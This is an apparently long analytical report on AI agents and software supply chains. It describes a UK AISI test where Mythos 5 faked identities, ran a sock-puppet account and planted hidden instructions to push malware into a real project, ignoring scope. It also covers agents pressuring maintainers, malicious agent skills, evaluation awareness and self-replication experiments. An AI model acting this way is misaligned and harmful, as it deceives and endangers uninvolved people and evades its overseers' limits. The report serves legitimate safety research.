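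Several earlier defences failed. The exercise was not isolated, nobody was monitoring it in real time, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how far the model would go. Anthropic admitted it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The security company's scanner also failed to protect its credentials. Two of the three organisations in the July report did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

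The incident did not test the defences that protect ordinary users. A seven-day waiting period would have kept mlflow-ui off a developer's machine, but apparently no developer tried to install it. Code signing and provenance would have helped little, since Mythos 5 published the package itself. No user had to decide whether the program was worth installing, and no sandbox had to restrict it on a user's computer. PyPI's 18-minute response is good evidence that the registry can stop an openly malicious package from an AI, but not that it would notice a small hidden function in a program people wanted.

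## The attempt on an open-source project in a UK government test

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A week earlier, it had not needed to persuade anyone to install its package on PyPI.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for capture-the-flag exercises like the one behind the PyPI package. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents targeted real people and organisations with a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

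Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Some runs influenced each other, although AISI had kept them separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that an agent wrote rules for the others and asked them to share any solutions. Because some agents built on what others had left, the count of nine runs may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

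### A pull request that offered to fix a crash

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then guessed that the simulated network got some of its software from GitHub and searched there for a project it could use to get in. It chose one partly because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the network's records, but the developer had nothing to do with the test.

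Mythos 5 opened a pull request with malware hidden in it. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows the pull request titled as a fix for a crash. It is unclear whether the crash was real or whether the change would have fixed it. If the fix was real, this is the closest an AI agent is known to have come to the scheme of giving people useful software with a function they don't know about. Even if the fix was worthless, a maintainer would have seen an ordinary offer of help, like the stranger's fix for sideways pictures in the photo sorter.

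The model then created a second account and used it to pose as a user who had independently checked the code. It also emailed developers under invented names and left hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. Lasse Collin faced similar pressure at XZ Utils, probably from invented people, but that lasted months, whereas this entire run took 34.5 hours.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* gives the fullest account of what followed. Mythos 5 changed the code to look harmless, claimed the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing, and used the second account to defend itself. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he later told Reuters that the two accounts' replies had made him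 doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 then tried to add the malicious code again while appearing to correct it, and continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but Mythos 5 briefly had access to the sandbox where a suspicious outsider was testing its code. Once again, it had reached a machine used to examine malware. The project was also small. In later tests, Mythos 5 often argued that the project could not be genuine because each release had only a few downloads. Even if the project had accepted the malicious code, the model would have gained far less reach than through a popular package.

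AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. That seems right for the pull request. GitHub suspended at least one agent's account, but the malicious change stayed open until people dealt with it. Demir's experience also shows why the fake supporter mattered, since two accounts agreeing with each other nearly outweighed one person who was correct.

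Claude helped Demir, which is mildly reassuring about using a model to review code written by another model from the same developer. But Demir already suspected the code and had run it himself, so Claude did not have to notice the problem unprompted.

### How much the test itself contributed

AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Given those conditions, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

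The task was also misconfigured in some runs. SC Media reports that agents on the harder of the two ranges received the instructions for the easier one, which barred them from the network they needed for the intended solution. A model that followed these instructions could not finish. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with the flawed instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. In those runs it was acting against its instructions, not filling a gap in them.

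The bad instructions do not fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because according to AISI, agents also took them in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. A person hired to test a company's security would not usually need a written rule against deceiving an unrelated programmer, and AISI had assumed the same of models with alignment training.

AISI stresses that the public cannot use models in this configuration. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without the classifiers outside the test, for defensive security work. To recreate the test conditions, they would still have to give an agent a similar task and open internet access. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

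AISI discovered the problem on the morning of July 28, when its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. AISI monitored its systems in general, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

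AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, containing more than 212,000 messages, and scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it no longer gives agents internet access by default. In October, AISI (2026) called such protections essential whether or not a model behaves as expected.

In August, AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to The Record, this smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, stating that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. AISI thought this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is weak evidence about what Mythos 5 believed, because the smaller model could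 have refused in the same way even if every target had been simulated.

### Sixteen corrections to the model's notes

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study in October, provided a better test. During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and stated that they were part of the exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether it would stop if it had better information.

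An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers made such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They removed misleading words like "persona", then added up to 16 corrections stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions. The researchers tried nine versions, from no corrections to all 16, and sampled each 25 times.

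They also used the edited summaries to ask Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test. With about four corrections, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 corrections it continued the attack in all 25 samples.

The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack. It still continued in 3 of 25 samples, or 12%. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

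An explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks, but evidence that a real person would be harmed stopped none. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, a fresh reminder about scope also usually stopped the model, but plainly telling it that the internet was real changed its behaviour too. Part of the difference may come from AISI's stricter standard for stopping, since its researchers counted a run as a continued attack even if the model only prepared for a harmful action.

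The instruction's position may also have mattered. It appeared in the model's summary of its own work, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about scope would often come from the user or the system's operator instead. A model might obey those more reliably. It is still worrying that the model sometimes ignored a prohibition it had just read.

### Bad reasons for thinking a person is simulated

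The researchers collected 15 arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and judged all of them clearly invalid. The most common one appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person, so the maintainer could not be one. This argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

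Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. The researchers think this was "motivated reasoning", much like the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in the PyPI incident. They hypothesise that training favours such reasoning when it helps models finish tasks, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

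All the invalid arguments favoured the view that the situation was simulated, which the researchers take as a sign of motive. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they studied only a case with a real maintainer, where a model that simply assumes every exercise is staged would make the same one-sided mistakes. It would help to test the model on tasks that are harder to finish if it believes a person is simulated. But assuming that everything is staged cannot explain the attacks under summaries from which Mythos 5, when asked, concluded that a real person would be harmed.

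Either way, Mythos 5 was apparently trying to complete the exercise. Nothing in the reports suggests that it wanted lasting access to anyone's computer for purposes of its own. The case is therefore good evidence that a model will attack outsiders to complete an assigned task, but it provides hardly any evidence about why a model might seek lasting access without such a task.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the study's main comparison, all except Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack from summaries, even though they said, when asked about the same summaries, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

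The models also often attacked without visibly considering the consequences. Depending on the model, they explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

All those replays began with an attack already under way. To measure how often models would start one, AISI built a separate evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the environment. The researchers recorded how far each model went against an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. A model might first investigate the outsider and develop an attack, steps that affected nobody else. It could then create a fake identity, try to influence a human reviewer and finally try to deliver malicious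 code.

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
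| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 never developed and tested an attack on an outsider, and when it explained why, it mostly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed one, but usually gave up because of obstacles it had met or expected. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past those obstacles. That fits the rise in the rate among OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

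Finding no attacks in 300 runs also does not rule out a low attack rate. If the runs were independent, a model that attacked 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no attacks. Each scenario appeared three times, so the runs were not fully independent and the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% figure is probably too low. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, and might behave differently on the real internet. Even so, the targets were outside the task it had been given.

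Mythos 5's 60% does not predict how often it would do this in ordinary work, because all the scenarios were hacking exercises that began with the model already stuck. Mythos 5 also scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's original test on the real internet, though that test counted different actions.

Mythos 5.1 also behaved quite differently in the two October experiments. It tried to deliver malicious code in only one of 300 scenario runs, but it often continued the attack from the incident when given Mythos 5's summary. It may be much less likely to start an attack than to continue one already in progress. That would matter wherever one agent hands unfinished work to another.

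### Better training, or noticing the test

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They may be better aligned, or they may behave well because they are better at recognising alignment tests. In the second case, the low rates would be much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

A model that recognises a test may look worse or better than it would in real use. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and sees no victim, or hold back because it suspects its own conduct is being examined. AISI's researchers tracked both beliefs, and the second makes the newer Anthropic models' results harder to interpret.

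Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. After reading Opus 5.5's reasoning by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that its improvement in the replays might partly reflect this awareness, which generally led models not to attack. They could not separate this effect from better alignment.

Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, and Opus 5 did so in only 1%. Suppose Opus 5 were exactly as willing to attack as Mythos 5, but never did so when it recognised a test. By a rough calculation, it would have had to recognise the test in more than 98% of its runs.

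*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures Anthropic has published on how often its models notice tests. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic measured the share of transcripts in which treating the situation as a test shaped one of the model's choices. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5 had recognised AISI's test only 32% of the time, it would still have attacked in about 41% of the scenarios.

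Given these numbers, test awareness alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, and training probably explains part of it. But Anthropic's figures come from its own audits, and AISI's scenarios may have been much easier to recognise as tests. A model can also suspect it is being tested without writing that down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, the model said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had rarely mentioned this possibility while working.

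cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes its latest model's behaviour. Such an estimate would help a great deal here. Researchers could vary how obviously a scenario is a test and see whether the attack rate changes with it. If a newer model still held back when it had no apparent suspicion, the case for better training would be much stronger.

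Anthropic cautiously favours training as the explanation. XenoSpectrum reports that the company's October assessment also found that newer models did far less of this, and suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation because it sells the newer models. AISI also has an interest, because it designed the test that went wrong and looks better if most of the fault lies with the model. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is not fully independent. METR, which is already examining Anthropic's own incidents, is to review this one too.

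Anthropic was harsher about Mythos 5 in October than in August. In its August statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October it was calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It rated the incident about as serious as the one on PyPI, although Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried the permitted methods first.

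## AI agents whose useful code people accepted

The maintainer in the UK government test closed the pull request from Mythos 5. Other AI agents have had more success with real projects. The cases below are evidence about the first of the four conditions, whether people will take software from an AI because it is useful. Nobody has shown that the code in these cases was malicious.

### A hundred pull requests in two weeks

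In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent that could "actually write and ship code, not just chat", according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). It mentioned at least six accepted pull requests at OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers, and said it wanted to contribute to other important projects.

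The agent's GitHub account was created on February 1. Within two weeks the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and maintainers had accepted several of them, some at major projects, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. The agent also emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, using its accepted changes as references. The headline suggests that maintainers did not realise they were dealing with an AI, though the agent told Lawson in its email that it was one.

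Lawson works for Socket, the security company that disclosed the first Shai-Hulud worm. Socket calls what the agent did "reputation farming" and argues that it could enable supply-chain attacks. An agent that submits changes on this scale can quickly build the kind of record that earns maintainers' trust. By contrast, Jia Tan worked on XZ for fourteen months before being able to add code directly.

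It is fair to reply that the projects gained real improvements. Maintainers reviewed the changes and wanted them, and a good fix is no worse because its author is an AI looking for paid work. Plenty of people contribute to open source partly to find a job. But Socket is worried about what the account could do later with the trust it had earned.

If at least six of the pull requests went to OpenClaw, the other 94 repositories received about one each, so hardly any maintainer had worked with the agent for long. But some maintainers hand over publishing rights quickly, as event-stream's creator did.

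OpenClaw's maintainers have also learned to be careful with counts of accepted changes. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), maintainer Vincent Koc says people copied other contributors' pull requests to build credibility, because the project showed badges for how many changes it had accepted from each person. The maintainers now look for screenshots, tests and a record of the contributor's conversation with their AI agent. This evidence probably helps them tell careful contributors from careless ones, but it is less likely to reveal a dishonest one, since an agent can produce all of it.

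### A refusal, and an argument that worked

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes a less friendly encounter in the same month. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib accepts new code only if a person can show that they understand it. The agent then looked up his past contributions and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. It later apologised and kept sending changes to other projects.

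Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. The aim was to train new contributors to matplotlib, and accepting the agent's work would not have done that. The developers later decided that they would not have accepted the change from anyone, because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running it.

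The agent's post did not get the code into matplotlib. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account. His estimate is informal, and he was the person under attack, but it suggests that similar pressure might work on a maintainer with less support.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The file that defined the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down". When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

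Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity that spanned both the attack and the apology. These are rough personal estimates, because the operator's story can't be verified. If the story is true, a person gave the agent its job, but not necessarily its whole personality. The agent could edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared in it. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent then changed it.

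*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes how an AI agent submitted an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer and answered a maintainer's objections with AI-written justifications until the maintainer gave in. It's FOSS reports that the installer's developers later reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. Adam Williamson, who works on testing at Fedora, traced the suspicious activity back to April 7, seven weeks before he raised the alarm. He had found nothing that looked outright malicious, and the motive is still unknown.

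The difference between the two projects' rules may have mattered. matplotlib's policy let Shambaugh refuse without winning a technical argument. Fedora allows AI-assisted contributions if a person discloses the use of AI and takes responsibility for the result. This rule was little help against an agent using the account of a contributor who said someone had stolen his credentials. An agent can keep arguing as long as someone pays for its computing, so a maintainer who has to answer every point will probably tire first.

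Axios reported in March that agents were mostly flooding the best-known projects, which have more people to deal with them. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project, Trickster, told Axios that maintainers like him were "just praying that we don't become the next target".

### Who reads the code

Coding agents now open thousands of pull requests a day, but it is hard to tell what share of public code AI writes. A change written by an agent may carry the name of the person using it, and the attackers behind the npm worms sometimes put an AI's name on their own work.

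In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), the maintainer of 20 repositories for CPAN, Perl's package registry, describes using an AI tool that worked through a queue of tasks, even overnight. The maintainer reviewed and accepted 575 pull requests in three weeks and published 58 releases. The pull requests dealt with memory leaks, security holes and old bugs that nobody had found time to fix.

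The article was written to answer people who accused the maintainer of letting an AI add unchecked code to critical software. The code did have a reviewer, who already looked after the packages. But 575 pull requests in 21 days is about 27 a day. Even with eight hours of review every day, each would get less than 18 minutes, including the time spent on releases. That may be plenty for a small fix, but it is not much time to look for a function that someone has tried to hide.

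People who used these packages received the changes as updates from a maintainer they already relied on, so they did not have to decide whether they wanted software from an AI. If a trusted person accepts an AI's code, that code can become widely used without the AI attracting any users itself.

OpenClaw's maintainers face far more submissions. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that people and agents opened 16,859 pull requests there in March 2026, more than 540 a day. One maintainer told GitHub that some contributors ran "automated software factories" that searched the project for problems and sent in hundreds of pull requests. Another maintainer has GitHub's Copilot review every pull request from an AI. Automated checks also look for weak changes before the project accepts a pull request.

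Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, says "nobody cares if you wrote the code or not", as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. The rule is sensible for a project that could not turn away everyone who uses AI. But when one AI writes a change and another explains it to the maintainer, the maintainer may know the code only through the explanation. The tests of AI code reviewers suggest that an independent reviewer could still catch a hidden function, but the maintainer's approval provides less assurance than it used to.

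### The access people gave OpenClaw

Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By mid-February 2026, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub (Willison, 2026). By late August it had about 388,000 stars, and GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in its history. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so these figures indicate interest, not the number of users. Shambaugh wrote in February that the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but he gave no source.

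OpenClaw runs on the user's device and takes requests through the messaging apps they already use. It can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's website that nothing with those abilities "is safe by default". OpenClaw is designed on the assumption that each agent serves one trusted person. Anyone else who can give the agent instructions can use that person's tools through it.

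Many people willingly accepted this. When OpenClaw's maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach, users complained, even though looser limits could lead to security incidents. The technical publisher O'Reilly calls OpenClaw "a proof of market" for personal agents with access to people's applications. O'Reilly was advertising a course on OpenClaw at the time, but the growth figures support its claim.

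OpenClaw's success shows that people will sometimes install a program that asks for very wide access. It does not show that they would install one published by an AI, because OpenClaw was a person's project. Checking permissions could have helped users spot the browser extensions, since a video downloader that asks for access to Zoom looks suspicious. That defence is weaker against a personal assistant, which can have a plausible reason to read email, open files and run commands, so users might see nothing odd in the permissions of a dishonest one.

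### Malicious add-ons in the store

People can extend OpenClaw with skills, which consist mostly of written instructions for doing a particular task. A skill may contain no program code, but the agent can carry out its instructions with whatever access it has. The main store for skills is ClawHub.

On February 1, 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign of malicious skills there, known as ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify AI agents, gives Koi's first count as 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, or about 12%. A later scan by the security company Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700. One skill posed as a weather assistant and stole the keys that programs use to access online services. Others stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

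Publishing a skill required only a short text file and an account at least a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Nobody had verified who owned the accounts, so at first they looked like any other new publishers. Once Koi had found the first malicious skills, the rest were easier to connect because so few accounts had published so many.

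ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Once notified, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Five is far fewer than 1,184, but that figure includes only those one research group found.

Xiong and Zhang measured how well the store's three scanners work. Two people with software security experience read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that deserved a closer look, a broader category than malicious skills. The researchers then used the sample to estimate rates for a group of 276 skills.

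| Scanner | Share it flagged of the skills that people thought deserved a closer look |
|---|---|
| Language model | 61% |
| VirusTotal, which combines results from many security tools | 25% |
| Automatic analysis of the skill's files | 22% |

Among skills that no scanner flagged, people judged that about 24% deserved a closer look. All 276 skills were March 2026 versions, so the rates may differ for the rest of the store. The scanners also flag harmless skills. In one month, ClawHub's moderators closed more than 700 cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose work the system had wrongly marked as suspicious.

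The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that attackers on a different store, skills.sh, copied real skills and kept the copies harmless while installations built up, then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though Zenity Labs, the security company that found the campaign, says this is not a count of separate victims. The store's operator and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but people who had already installed one had to delete it themselves.

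These attackers did much the same thing as the owners of Clean Master, but with software for AI agents. As far as the reports show, humans ran the campaigns on both stores.

### Winning users

The agents at OpenClaw, matplotlib and Fedora offered changes to projects that already had many users, so they didn't have to find any. An AI that wrote its own program would start with no users, and finding them may be harder than writing the program.

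ClawHub's figures give some idea of how often a typical new product is downloaded. In June 2026, the store had 65,175 skills with about 62 million downloads between them. Half had 515 downloads or fewer, while the most popular tenth received 47% of the total. These figures do not separate skills written by people from those written by agents.

Even 515 probably overstates how many people used a typical skill. Automated tools may account for some of the downloads, and the attackers behind ClawHavoc inflated theirs to rank above legitimate skills. Almost 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, which suggests little enthusiasm but doesn't prove that nobody used them, because most users of free software never leave feedback.

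The timing also made it harder to stand out, since more than 26,000 of the skills listed in June dated from March alone. If AI makes software easy to write, an AI publisher has to compete with everyone else who can now write it. Good software may still attract attention, but usefulness is less of an advantage when a store offers dozens of useful programs for the same task.

Human attackers have often avoided this problem by imitating software that was already popular. ClawHavoc used names that resembled well-known skills, the skills.sh campaign copied real ones, and postmark-mcp took both its code and its name from a real company. The people behind MaskVPN and Clean Master built audiences for their own products, but this took several years, and prosecutors say Wang also paid distributors to spread his.

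Agents have made some attempts at promotion. Kai Gritun emailed maintainers directly, and MJ Rathbun, on its operator's instructions, kept a blog about its work. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product to OpenClaw, leaving the maintainers to work out which of several duplicates was the original. These cases show that agents can easily contact people and publish advertising, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can persuade people to install something and keep using it.

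OpenClaw became popular within weeks, but people promoted it heavily, and one company even alluded to it in a Super Bowl commercial. An unknown AI publisher could not count on such promotion. It might have an easier time if other agents chose the software, since they already install many packages without asking anyone. An agent may ignore a famous name or a friend's recommendation, but it could still rely on download counts and ratings, which the ClawHavoc attackers faked.

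## Whether a foothold would let an AI spread

If an AI won users for a program of its own, what it gained would depend on what was running on their machines, because "spread" can mean three things.

Spreading can mean that code the AI wrote runs on many computers. This takes little computing power. Walker's game ran on the mainframes of 1975, and the home computers in 911 S5 only had to relay other people's traffic. The code needs an internet connection if it has to send something out or receive instructions, and the main expense is the servers at the other end. But the AI itself isn't on those machines. If its developer shut the model down, the code would keep doing what it did before, but nothing would direct it.

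The installed code can also call a model hosted elsewhere, sending text to a data centre and carrying out the instructions in the reply. Almost any laptop can do this, but the connection has to keep working and someone has to pay the model's provider for each request. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an agent such as OpenClaw is defined by text files totalling around 50 KB. Copying those files, which would fit in an email, would in a sense copy the agent, though not the model behind it. Someone could also pair the files with a different model, though the agent might then behave differently.

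Finally, copies of the model itself could run on the machines. A model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without a provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. The weights of a closed model such as Claude Mythos 5 stay on servers where the developer controls access, so a closed model would first have to get its own weights out. Each machine would also need a lot of memory, preferably on a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once), and a connection that can handle a very large download. The AI would pay nothing to use machines it had spread to, while renting suitable ones costs dollars an hour.

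### A large model and an ordinary laptop

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Parameters commonly take up one byte each, but they can be reduced to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters, so it needs about 122 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. A laptop with 16 GB could hold about an eighth of it. At half a byte per parameter, the model would still need the memory of nearly four such laptops. It uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it faster than its size suggests, but it may need any of the others for the next token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

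| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| A closed model of 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 billion | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB |

The last row is a guess at the size of the largest closed models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A model that size would fill the memory of more than 300 laptops. The 27-billion-parameter model could barely fit on one, and it would leave so little memory for anything else that the owner would probably notice. The smallest model fits comfortably but is the least capable.

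A group of machines can share a model that is too big for any one of them. Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe such experiments at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

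Zhou and Freeman also estimated the computing power of a much larger group of devices, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. A criminal network called Kimwolf once infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. An AI that took over that many would gain about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. That is very little computing power for two million hijacked devices, so an AI with any money would do better to rent, unless it had reason to think nobody would rent to it.

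### What the tests have measured

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2025, was the first detailed attempt to measure whether models could replicate on their own. It separately tested whether they could obtain resources, get weights out of a developer's systems, deploy them on new hardware, and keep access to that hardware. None of the seven models could do all of these. They did well at navigating the websites of companies that rent out computing, but worse at setting up copies and keeping them running.

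The best of the seven, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once when the institute gave it ten tries, on 15 of 20 families of tasks. A model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would meet that standard. Air and colleagues note that by the end of 2025, the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence in May 2026 by telling an agent to break into a server with a known weakness, copy a model onto it and get the copy working. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

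| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's model instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could set up another company's model on a stranger's server, and is not evidence that Claude can copy itself. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the copies could repeat the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

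Opus 4, one of the older models, gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but only two ended with a working copy. If a user had willingly installed software that gave it a foothold, Opus 4 could have skipped the break-in, but that would not have helped it make a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 could do both.

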